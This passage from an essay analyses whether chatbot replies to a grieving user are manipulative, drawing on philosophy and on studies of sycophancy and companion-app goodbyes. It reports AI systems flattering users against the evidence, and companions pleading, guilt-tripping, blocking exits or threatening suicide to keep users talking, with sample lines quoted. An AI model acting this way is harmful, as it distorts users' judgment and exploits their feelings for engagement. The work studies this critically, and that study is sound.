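Noggle's 1996 paper, Mills, and Barnhill's draft all judge beliefs and feelings by the influencer's own standards. On this view, Janice's father manipulates her only if he thinks her guilt is excessive. People judge lying the same way, since someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is mistaken but isn't a liar. Another advantage, Klenk points out, is that the theory doesn't have to establish which beliefs and emotions are objectively correct. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Barnhill suggested in 2014 that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

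The influencer's standard fails for a system that has no opinions. By that standard, a friend who tells Maya that her ex never cared may be manipulating her only if the friend doesn't believe it. If the assistant has no view about her ex, nothing it writes can conflict with its own view, so none of its replies would count as manipulation, however misleading they were. We could use the company's opinions instead in the scripted history, where someone chose the words knowing that they would go to users whose relationships the company knew nothing about, but in the trained history nobody at the company has any opinion about Maya's ex.

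We could also use Maya's own standards to judge which beliefs and feelings are warranted. She presumably wants to believe what the evidence supports, so a reply that ignores the evidence would fail by those standards. But people can hold standards that hurt them. If Maya thinks that anyone whose partner leaves must have deserved it, a reply that deepens her guilt would meet her standard.

An objective standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because any reader of the conversation can check whether something in it supports the claim that Maya's ex never cared. The assistant can't find out whether a belief about a private matter like this is true, so the practical test is whether the evidence supports it. But a sincere friend who misreads the relationship also fails this test, since the belief they give Maya is just as unsupported. An objective standard can therefore identify a faulty reply,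 but calling the reply manipulation also requires knowing something about why it took that form.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts support. Training on user approval encourages it. On the trickery account, a sycophantic reply gives users a faulty belief, often about themselves.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their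 rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each compared a sycophantic reply or chatbot with one that disapproved of what the person had done. The last two columns show the differences between the groups on seven-point scales.

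| Participants | What they did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being in a conflict and read one reply, in a warm or machine-like style | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| 801 | Did the same, but with a reply that supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

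When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those whose AI had disapproved of their behaviour apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had flattered them. Participants still rated the flattering responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". A warm style made no significant difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, which suggests that the AI's verdict influenced them rather than its friendly tone.

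The size of these effects depends on the comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite. The instructions set both verdicts before the user had given any facts. The difference between the groups may therefore combine warranted guilt that the flattering chatbot removed with unwarranted guilt that the disapproving one caused. This is less of a concern for the imagined conflicts, because forum readers had already judged those actions to be wrong.

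In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) mainly compared sycophantic chatbots with a neutral one, and the effect on judgment largely disappeared. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. They did become slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The strong evidence that flattery distorts people's view of a conflict therefore comes from comparing it with disapproval, and the evidence is weak when flattery is compared with neutrality.

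Users' liking for flattery also has limits. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people critical to gushing replies to personal conflicts. As validation increased, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell. Outside personal conflicts, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with chatbots that differed in how agreeable they were. People found the chatbot instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying, but how often they changed their opinions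 didn't differ significantly between chatbots.

Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic seems to do little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they felt just as understood, and the banner didn't reliably change whether they thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The data don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that disclosure wouldn't cure this kind of influence.

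### Validating a feeling and endorsing a judgment

Suppose Maya also writes that her ex was selfish and that she was the only one trying. The assistant could answer, "It sounds lonely to feel that you were the only one trying." Or it could answer, "You were the only one trying. Your ex was selfish and didn't deserve you." Both replies are sympathetic, but the first validates a feeling, which Maya knows better than anyone, while the second endorses a judgment about her ex after hearing only one side.

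*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) found that these two kinds of support, soothing people and endorsing their view of events, vary almost independently. Across nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, the correlation between the two was 0.04. Instructing the model to answer as a close friend made its replies more soothing and more endorsing than the default. Instructing it to answer as a therapist also made them more soothing but less endorsing, which suggests that a system can comfort people without taking their side.

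Users may not notice the difference. Ordinary raters spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they found the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful. The trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so the boundary isn't sharp.

One reason is that validating a feeling can indirectly endorse a judgment. "It makes sense that you're angry" could mean that Maya's anger is understandable given what she believes, or that her ex did something to deserve it. The assistant can avoid this ambiguity by adding "if that's how it was". Reply A doesn't need that qualifier because "it makes sense that this still hurts" assumes only that the relationship ended two weeks ago.

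Endorsing a judgment is sometimes appropriate. If Maya wrote that her ex had hit her, replying "That was wrong, and it wasn't your fault" would be well supported, and withholding it would be cruel. As Chi and colleagues say, moral agreement can affirm someone who has been treated unfairly.

Reply B fails because it has no such support, so its claims could be true only by luck. "Your ex never cared about you" is a claim about another person's feelings over a whole relationship, and it invites Maya to replace grief with contempt, which may not fit what happened. "You did nothing wrong" contradicts Maya's suggestion that the break-up might be her fault, but it is still sycophantic because it tells her what she would probably like to hear. If she treated her ex badly, some guilt is fitting, and it might lead her to apologise or act differently next time.

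## Manipulation as pressure and the exploitation of vulnerability

According to the pressure account, some manipulation works by making it hard to refuse, though not so hard that the person has no reasonable choice. The account starts from cases that involve no deception, such as a teenager openly nagging for a phone. Reply C could likewise keep Maya awake without giving her any false beliefs. Most of the philosophers who describe such pressure think it is only one way of manipulating people, so their view is compatible with the trickery account.

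### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example of manipulation as pressure in a 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A patient needs a drug, and his doctor, rather than convincing or coercing him, makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient still isn't convinced, but he takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, but it would have been awkward and difficult.

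Joel Feinberg similarly places manipulation on a spectrum of force, between coercive pressure and simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say coercion begins when incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood also discuss forms of manipulation that consist of pressure.

Some companion apps come close to that boundary. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A user who half believed the threat might feel unable to leave. Maya, by contrast, risks at most a brief feeling that she has been unkind if she closes the app.

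That mild pressure explains how Reply C could work on someone who knows that the assistant won't be lonely. Many people find it uncomfortable to walk away from a plea, just as the patient finds it awkward to disappoint a doctor he disagrees with. Like the parent who gives in to nagging, Maya may sensibly decide to stay five more minutes to avoid the discomfort, so Reply C can work on her without the weakness of will that Noggle's theory requires.

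But decent people also pressure each other all the time. A friend who truthfully says she is lonely makes it harder for Maya to hang up, and few people would call her manipulative. Someone who stops a guest from driving home drunk may have to pressure him hard. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as letting the drunk guest drive. Her view explains why pressure is sometimes right, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excessive influence. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who keeps giving rational arguments to a person who doesn't want to hear them also goes too far, but isn't manipulating anyone.

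Pressure therefore needs some further feature to count as manipulation, which may be that there is no good reason for it. The friend's loneliness gives Maya a reason to stay on the phone, and her discomfort about hanging up responds to that reason. If the assistant isn't lonely, there is no such reason for her discomfort about leaving it.

### Playing on a weakness

In 1978, Joel Rudinow started from the idea that a manipulator tries to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a weakness that he thinks will make the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore drops pressure as a separate item and keeps the other two. On this view, a teenager who nags his mother at random may only be annoying her, but he is manipulating her if he saves his nagging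 for the evenings when she is exhausted.

The word "supposed" makes the definition depend on what the manipulator believes. This works for a fraudster who wrongly thinks someone is lonely, because he is still trying to manipulate her. It works less well for a chatbot, because the scripted history is the only one in which someone at the company expected users to find a plea hard to refuse. The influencer's standard in the trickery account had the same problem.

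Rudinow's definition also joins two quite different things with an "or" and doesn't explain why both are manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. Reply C fits her description because it combines a doubtful claim about loneliness with a small penalty for leaving. But her description doesn't cover every case, such as peer pressure without falsehood or misdirection without pressure.

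### Manipulation as a matter of degree

Perhaps no single feature is common to all cases of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature commonly associated with manipulation is either necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen's cluster view develops this idea with ten criteria. Besides the six already listed with the trickery account, he includes the intensity of the intention, whether the influence bypasses or subverts rational control, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan.

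By these criteria, the displeased doctor is a mild manipulator. He uses the patient's wish for approval, but he does it openly and apparently for the patient's benefit. A company that scripts Reply C acts for its own benefit and treats Maya as one of thousands of people it can use to lengthen sessions, so its influence is much closer to a typical case of manipulation.

Cohen thinks that people recognise manipulation by perceiving it, which fits a concept that has no strict definition. The drawback is that two people can agree on every fact about a reply, disagree about whether it is manipulative, and have no definition to settle it. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, also denies that manipulation necessarily disrespects people.

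### Responding to a weakness or exploiting it

Rudinow and Cohen both link manipulation to using a person's weaknesses, but emotional support also responds to weakness. Someone who wants to comfort Maya and someone who wants to keep her online would both act on the fact that she is sad, alone, and unable to sleep.

Chatbots respond to distress in distinctive ways. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with three systems. When users were distressed, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, tended to give advice, while the companion app Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. Tentative comparisons between users suggest that Replika gave more advice to people who were strongly attached to it. None of this amounts to exploitation, because a good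 nurse also treats a frightened patient differently from a calm one.

One way to tell manipulation from support is to ask whose interest the influence serves. Chen and Hiniker use this test when they define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, serving the product at the user's expense. The expense to the user is essential to the definition, because therapists also earn their living from other people's distress. Goodbyes are a good place to apply the test. During a conversation, the user and a company that profits from long sessions may both want it to continue, but once the user says good night, only the company still has an interest in prolonging it.

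It isn't always obvious what a person's interest is. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) distinguishes what someone wants now from what she wants on reflection. Its example is giving a cigarette to a person who craves one but wants to stop smoking. Similarly, Maya might want to be talked out of going to bed at 1 a.m., even if on reflection she would rather sleep. The test also can't show by itself that an influence isn't manipulative, since the displeased doctor serves his patient's interest and still seems to manipulate him.

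Another test is whether the influence relieves the weakness or preserves and deepens it. This can be hard to judge with lonely users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps alleviate loneliness, while *Cruel companionship* (2025) argues that such products can commodify intimacy through emotionally manipulative design. Both could be right, because an app could ease someone's loneliness in the short term and make her more dependent on it over the years. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing a companion both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. An app that relieves loneliness but sends pleading messages at every goodbye might be better than no companion but worse than a version without the pleading, if that version would help just as much.

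Grief needs a slightly different standard, because a good reply shouldn't try to remove it. The dual process model, a well-known theory, describes mourners as alternating between facing their loss and taking a break from it to get on with life. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on this model to design gentler endings for people who lose an AI companion when a company discontinues it. Reply A leaves room for both facing the loss and taking a break, since it offers Maya a talk or some sleep. A reply that kept her reading old messages until dawn would interfere with the break.

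People who grieve for a chatbot, or can't bring themselves to leave one, also show that a product can create the vulnerability it later exploits. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. A company that encouraged that attachment and then used it to stop people from leaving couldn't defend itself by saying it was only meeting a need.

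We could also ask how the person would respond if she were thinking clearly about her situation. Maya would probably still welcome Reply A. She would ask how the assistant could know what it claims in Reply B, and she would see no reason to obey Reply C. This test has to keep her loss in place. If we asked instead whether each reply would work on her when she was at her best, rested, calm and well informed, we would rule out Reply C, which probably wouldn't keep her in the conversation at noon. But we would also rule out comfort, because Reply A would have no effect on someone who wasn't sad.

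Adolescents are difficult for this test because even at his best, a fifteen-year-old has the judgment of a fifteen-year-old. Chu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Imagining what a teenager would think as an adult is mostly guesswork, so it is safer to consider whether a reply serves his interests and whether it leaves him more or less able to cope. Many laws protect children without relying on what they would think as adults.

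Being young or lonely doesn't make every choice suspect, however. The encyclopedia recounts Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists were too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists disapproved of. Someone may use a companion app simply because they enjoy it. The tests work best together. An influence exploits a weakness if it relies on that weakness to get a result that leaves the person worse off and that they would reject when thinking clearly.

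### Goodbyes on six companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, 2025) is the largest study of how chatbots respond when people try to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot out of courtesy. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11 and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did after long conversations. Because a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, the app can respond before they go.

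The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently classified the reply. They found manipulative tactics in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness.

The study's headline average of 37.4% covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Some summaries give 43%, which doesn't match the current version. The figures describe how the apps responded to researchers after a brief chat, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive such messages.

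The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Participants talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then chose a farewell message to send. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of the tactics, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was on the apps and what participants did after receiving it.

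| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
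| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The most common tactic is also among the mildest, since a polite host might say "You're leaving already?" Anyone who doesn't consider such a remark manipulative will estimate lower rates of manipulation.

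### Why people stayed

The study's best-known finding is that manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This figure counts the messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and it is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain goodbye. The most effective tactic gained between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. Ordinary turn-taking may also account for part of the difference, because "One more thing" practically requires an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation.

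Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after every tactic, though not why they spent more time. Some evidently stayed to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. These explanations are less certain than the main result because the researchers assigned the replies at random but only measured the emotions.

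Some participants may also have kept replying out of politeness. Among the 250 who wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. After the emotional-neglect plea, 54% were polite and 21% pushed back. One person assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

This politeness supports the pressure account, because people who wanted to go stayed a little longer to avoid being rude. It is a problem for Rudinow, since courtesy is hardly a weakness, yet an influence can take advantage of it. Asking whether an influence would work on someone at her best doesn't help much either, because people at their best are often courteous.

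Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the fear-of-missing-out reply after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It worked equally well after both, so it didn't require much of a relationship. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune. But both conversations were far shorter than months with a companion, and guilt could matter far more to someone who has become attached to one.

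In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined that it came from an app they used. After the plea, they rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. Restraint had a similar effect, but appeals to fear of missing out had no effect. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this last kind. But participants rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they did detect it to some extent.

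In a talk with the same title as the study, De Freitas (2026) said that people who perceive a manipulative intention are less likely to stay in a conversation out of curiosity. This fits the hidden-influence account, which holds that noticing an influence gives a person some control over it. The plea and the restraint are much easier to recognize as manipulative, but they still kept people longer than a plain goodbye did.

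### What the study can't show about intention

The audit doesn't show why the apps wrote what they did. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or, as a side effect, from further training, and whether the designers knew how common the tactics were. The experiments can't answer these questions, because the researchers chose the manipulative replies used in them.

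Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave a conversation without pressuring them to stay. The researchers think it also supports the idea that a company's aims affect how its app behaves, which is plausible. But Flourish is a single app, and it may differ from the others in its underlying model and instructions as well as its purpose.

The differences between the apps are too large to be accidents of word choice, but a consistent pattern can have causes other than a plan to keep users online. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai. A character described as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because jealous boyfriends do so in fiction, and someone may have chosen him for that reason. Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of harmful traits in companions,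 including training data that expresses the trait, commercial incentives and the wish to make characters believable. They offer these as hypotheses for others to test.

Chen and Hiniker found similar behaviour in longer relationships. Participants' companions coaxed them into continuing, claimed to need their care and begged for love. The study doesn't replicate the farewell study, and its 16 participants, recruited partly through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, can't show how common the behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews and chat logs are weak evidence about what anyone designed the systems to do, even though they are good evidence of the behaviour itself.

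### The verdict on Reply C

Reply C closely resembles the emotional-neglect plea. The accounts in this section agree that it is manipulation in the scripted history. The company makes leaving uncomfortable, expects users to find the reply hard to resist, and gains from Maya's lost sleep. The reply doesn't respond to any need of hers, and she would have no reason to want it if she were thinking clearly.

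Reply A puts almost no pressure on Maya, because it offers sleep as readily as conversation. Her grief makes her receptive to the reply, but the reply doesn't use her grief to gain anything to her detriment, even if the company hopes she will choose to talk. Reply B doesn't penalize any choice either. It might exploit her wish to be blameless, but its main fault is that it gives her unsupported beliefs.

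The accounts disagree about whether Reply C is manipulative if nobody at the company wanted the plea. Maya feels the same discomfort whether the company wrote the words, training favoured them or chance produced them. If unwarranted pressure is enough for manipulation, Reply C is manipulative in all three cases. But Rudinow requires an attempt to influence her, and Kligman and Culver require someone to apply the pressure in a deliberate and calculated way. On either account, the trained version could count as manipulation only if the system itself can make such an attempt. On Cohen's cluster view, the same plea produced by chance would be even less manipulative than the trained version.

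## The case that manipulation requires an intention

Many definitions of manipulation, including those of Rudinow, Hanna, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues, require an intention. On these definitions, nobody manipulates Maya in the chance history. In the trained history, whether anyone manipulates her depends on whose intention counts and what an intention is.

### Luck, violation and blame

Suppose the radio plays a song that Maya and her ex used to love, and it upsets her so much that she writes to her ex that evening. The song gave her no reason to write, and she may not have noticed what it did to her mood, but nobody manipulated her. If her sister had put the song on to get the couple back together, that would be manipulation. The two cases differ only in the sister's purpose. Weather, hunger and tiredness also affect people's decisions, and a definition of manipulation that ignores purpose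 needs some other way to exclude them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports the same point. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse Jones, who takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, nobody can write to a grieving person without affecting how she feels. If manipulation requires an intention, that explains why most of those effects are no more objectionable than an accidental bump.

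Intention also helps explain why people feel violated by manipulation. According to Renzo, a manipulator takes over a person's ability to act on reasons and uses it for his own ends. Only someone with ends can do this. Renzo applies this even to manipulation for the target's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end on her. Maya could reasonably feel used if she learned that a company had chosen Reply C to keep her awake, but she would have less reason to if she learned that the words were a fluke. The feeling is weak evidence of manipulation, though, since people can feel used when nobody has used them.

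The last argument concerns blame. Someone who accuses another person of manipulation can ask "Why did you do that to me?", which makes sense only if that person had a reason. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the traditional definition of lying also includes an intention to deceive. But people blame careless drivers, who intend no harm. Blame may therefore require less than a deliberate plan, and several philosophers have weakened the intention requirement for manipulation for this reason.

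### Recklessness and unconscious aims

Marcia Baron analyzes a manipulator's state of mind much as criminal lawyers analyze a defendant's. She argues that a manipulator must aim to get another person to do something and be reckless in how he does it, with too little concern for that person as someone who makes her own decisions. He doesn't have to want to mislead her. Suppose a friend wants Maya to stop writing to her ex and tells her "Your ex never cared about you" without considering whether it is true. On Baron's view this can be manipulation, even though the friend means well and doesn't intend to deceive her.

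Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their own aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives her relatives extravagant presents when she thinks she gets too little attention from them, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but her giving still looks like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty. Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

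Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But the encyclopedia points out that young children often seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans, and that some adults manipulate out of habit. A theory would be strange if it implied that none of them could manipulate.

Joan's case shows that a manipulator's aim need not be conscious, but it doesn't show that manipulation needs no aim at all. Readers who think she manipulates her relatives probably infer an aim from the fact that her presents go to the people who neglect her. They assume that she acts from resentment, or a wish for attention, without noticing it. Recklessness, as Baron describes it, also seems to require a mind, because only someone capable of concern can show too little of it.

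A language model may feel neither resentment nor concern. Someone who accepts Baron's requirement could conclude that a chatbot's influence only resembles manipulation, look for the aim and the recklessness in the company instead, or argue that the system has an aim in a weaker sense.

### Influence that only resembles manipulation

The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes the influence of such technologies as "manipulation-like". On a similar view, machines can be said to "manipulate", but in a looser sense than people do. On either view, the trained Reply C isn't manipulation in the full sense unless some person's intention lies behind it.

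This view avoids claims about a model's mind that nobody can yet support. It also fits how people complain. Maya might write an angry letter to the company about Reply C, but she would gain little by demanding an explanation from the model.

Specifying how Reply C resembles manipulation is difficult. The song on the radio also changed Maya's decision without giving her a reason, so it resembles manipulation to some degree. If Reply C is manipulation-like and the song is not, they must differ in some feature other than intention. The obvious candidates are features that other accounts use to define manipulation, such as unwarranted beliefs or unjustified pressure. A defender of Nyholm's view therefore needs one of those accounts as well.

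The distinction could also become a loophole. If a rule prohibited only manipulation, a company could argue that its system merely exerts manipulation-like influence. A rule that covered both would protect users better, but then the distinction would matter mainly for deciding whom to blame.

### When the company knows

A defender of the intention requirement can also look for the aim and the recklessness in the company. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) ask when companies are morally responsible for harm that follows from conversations with their chatbots. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, but he couldn't change the copies already sold or control how anyone read them. Game developers, by contrast, can watch how people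 play and release updates. Riot Games, for example, analysed behaviour in *League of Legends* to find abusive players and intervene automatically.

AI companies have less control over the content than game developers do, because each user's messages shape the replies. Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the companies less responsible, because responsibility depends on whether a reasonably prudent company could foresee a harm and take steps to prevent it. Companies collect data on conversations, which helps them notice harmful patterns, and they can change a model after release. When Replika's makers noticed that their chatbots were sexually harassing users, they reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues accept that automated monitoring often misreads sarcasm and context, and that some harms are unpredictable.

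This is a theory of responsibility for harm. A company could be responsible for Maya's lost sleep without having manipulated her, just as a landlord can be responsible for a fall on a broken stair. Baron also requires an aim, which companies usually have because they want people to keep using the product. It is harder to tell whether a company is reckless about how its product keeps people using it, and the answer can change as the company learns more.

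In the trained version of Reply C, the company launches the model before anyone there has seen it plead with a user. The company may have been careless, especially since De Freitas and colleagues published their findings about companion apps in 2025. The encyclopedia mentions the view that a designer's lack of care is enough to make an algorithm manipulative. A few weeks later, a chart shows that conversations have started to continue after users say good night. If managers avoid finding out why, they are probably reckless. Then an employee reads the conversations, finds the pleas and reports them, and the company keeps them because they keep users talking. From that point the trained version is morally very close to the scripted one, because deciding to keep a sentence for its effect is much like deciding to write it.

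The company might instead keep the pleas because retraining the model would be expensive. It would then be knowingly accepting an effect it doesn't want, which is recklessness rather than intent, though some legal definitions count near-certain side effects as a form of intent. One test of which motive the company has is whether it would still keep the pleas if people stayed just as long without them.

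On this view, if Maya received identical pleas on Monday and Friday, only Friday's would be manipulation, because the company read the report on Wednesday. A defender can accept this odd result, because whether someone is lying also depends on what they know at the time.

A more serious problem is that anyone can download a model with openly available weights and run it at home, where its developer receives no data about the conversations. If the model generates messages pleading with the person who installed it, the developer may never find out. In that case, either nobody is manipulating that person or the system has an aim of its own.

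### Intention as a pattern of cause and effect

A functional intention is an aim that we ascribe to a system because its behaviour adapts to bring about a result, without any claim about whether the system is conscious. Ward and colleagues propose a definition based on what the agent would do if the result were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends her watering to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so destroying it is an unintended side effect.

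In simplified notation, let *a* be the reply that a system gave, *b* another reply that it could have given, and *O* an outcome. EU is expected utility, the average value of whatever the system is trying to maximise. The system intended *O* by giving reply *a* if, for some *b*:

EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as it would be after *a*) ≥ EU(*a*)

The definition also requires *O* to include nothing unnecessary, so that side effects don't count as intended. If several outcomes together were the system's reason for acting, it intended all of them.

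In a hypothetical example, Maya says good night on 100 nights, and a system scores 1 each time she stays and 0 each time she leaves.

| Nights | After a plain goodbye | After Reply C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | She stays | She stays |
| 30 | She leaves | She stays |
| 60 | She leaves | She leaves |

Reply C has an expected utility of 0.40, and a plain goodbye has 0.10. Now suppose that Maya is guaranteed to stay on the middle 30 nights whatever the system writes. The plain goodbye then also scores 0.40, so pleading no longer has an advantage. By this definition, the system intended to make her stay on those 30 nights. It didn't intend to make her stay on the 10 nights when she would have stayed anyway, because guaranteeing that she stays on those nights changes neither score. If the plea works by making her uncomfortable about leaving, the system also intended her discomfort, because the definition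 counts the means to an intended result as intended.

The verdict changes if the system scores points for good ratings and people rate pleas highly because they find them sweet. Even if Maya were guaranteed to stay, a plain goodbye would still earn a lower rating than a plea. The system would therefore intend her approval, while keeping her awake would be a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. So the trained history includes two cases, depending on what the training rewarded. In the chance history, her staying doesn't affect anything the system is trying to maximise, so the system can't intend it.

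Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave an earlier definition in 2018, which Ward and colleagues build on and criticise. On that definition, a system intends to bring about a particular outcome *o* by giving reply *a* if three conditions hold:

- It gave *a* in order to influence which outcome occurs.
- *o* is possible after *a*, or P(*o* | *a*) > 0.
- No other possible outcome is better for the system, or U(*o*) ≥ U(*o*′) for every *o*′ that is possible after *a*.

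The last condition can misidentify what a system intends. Suppose the system's score is the number of minutes the app stays open. Reply C sometimes keeps Maya talking for another half hour. On a few nights, she falls asleep with the app open before she reads the reply, and the timer runs until morning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts the overnight run as the intended outcome because it gives the system its highest score, even though no reply could have caused it. The definition doesn't count the extra half hour, which is the system's actual reason for pleading. Ward and colleagues' definition counts the extra half hour as intended and the overnight run as unintended, which seems right.

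Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intent under the behavioural version of their definition, which makes the definition harder to accept. By that standard, a thermostat arguably intends to warm the room, since it stops heating when the room is already warm. They reply that ascribing intent to a system is more appropriate the better it fits the model of a rational agent.

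A functional intention also meets only half of Baron's requirement, and the other half is something like recklessness. A system that scores points for long conversations may add the question at the end of Reply A with the intention of keeping Maya typing, yet offering her a choice between talk and sleep seems harmless. To find recklessness, we would have to test whether Maya's interests affect what the system writes, for example by seeing whether it still pleads after she mentions that she has an operation at seven in the morning.

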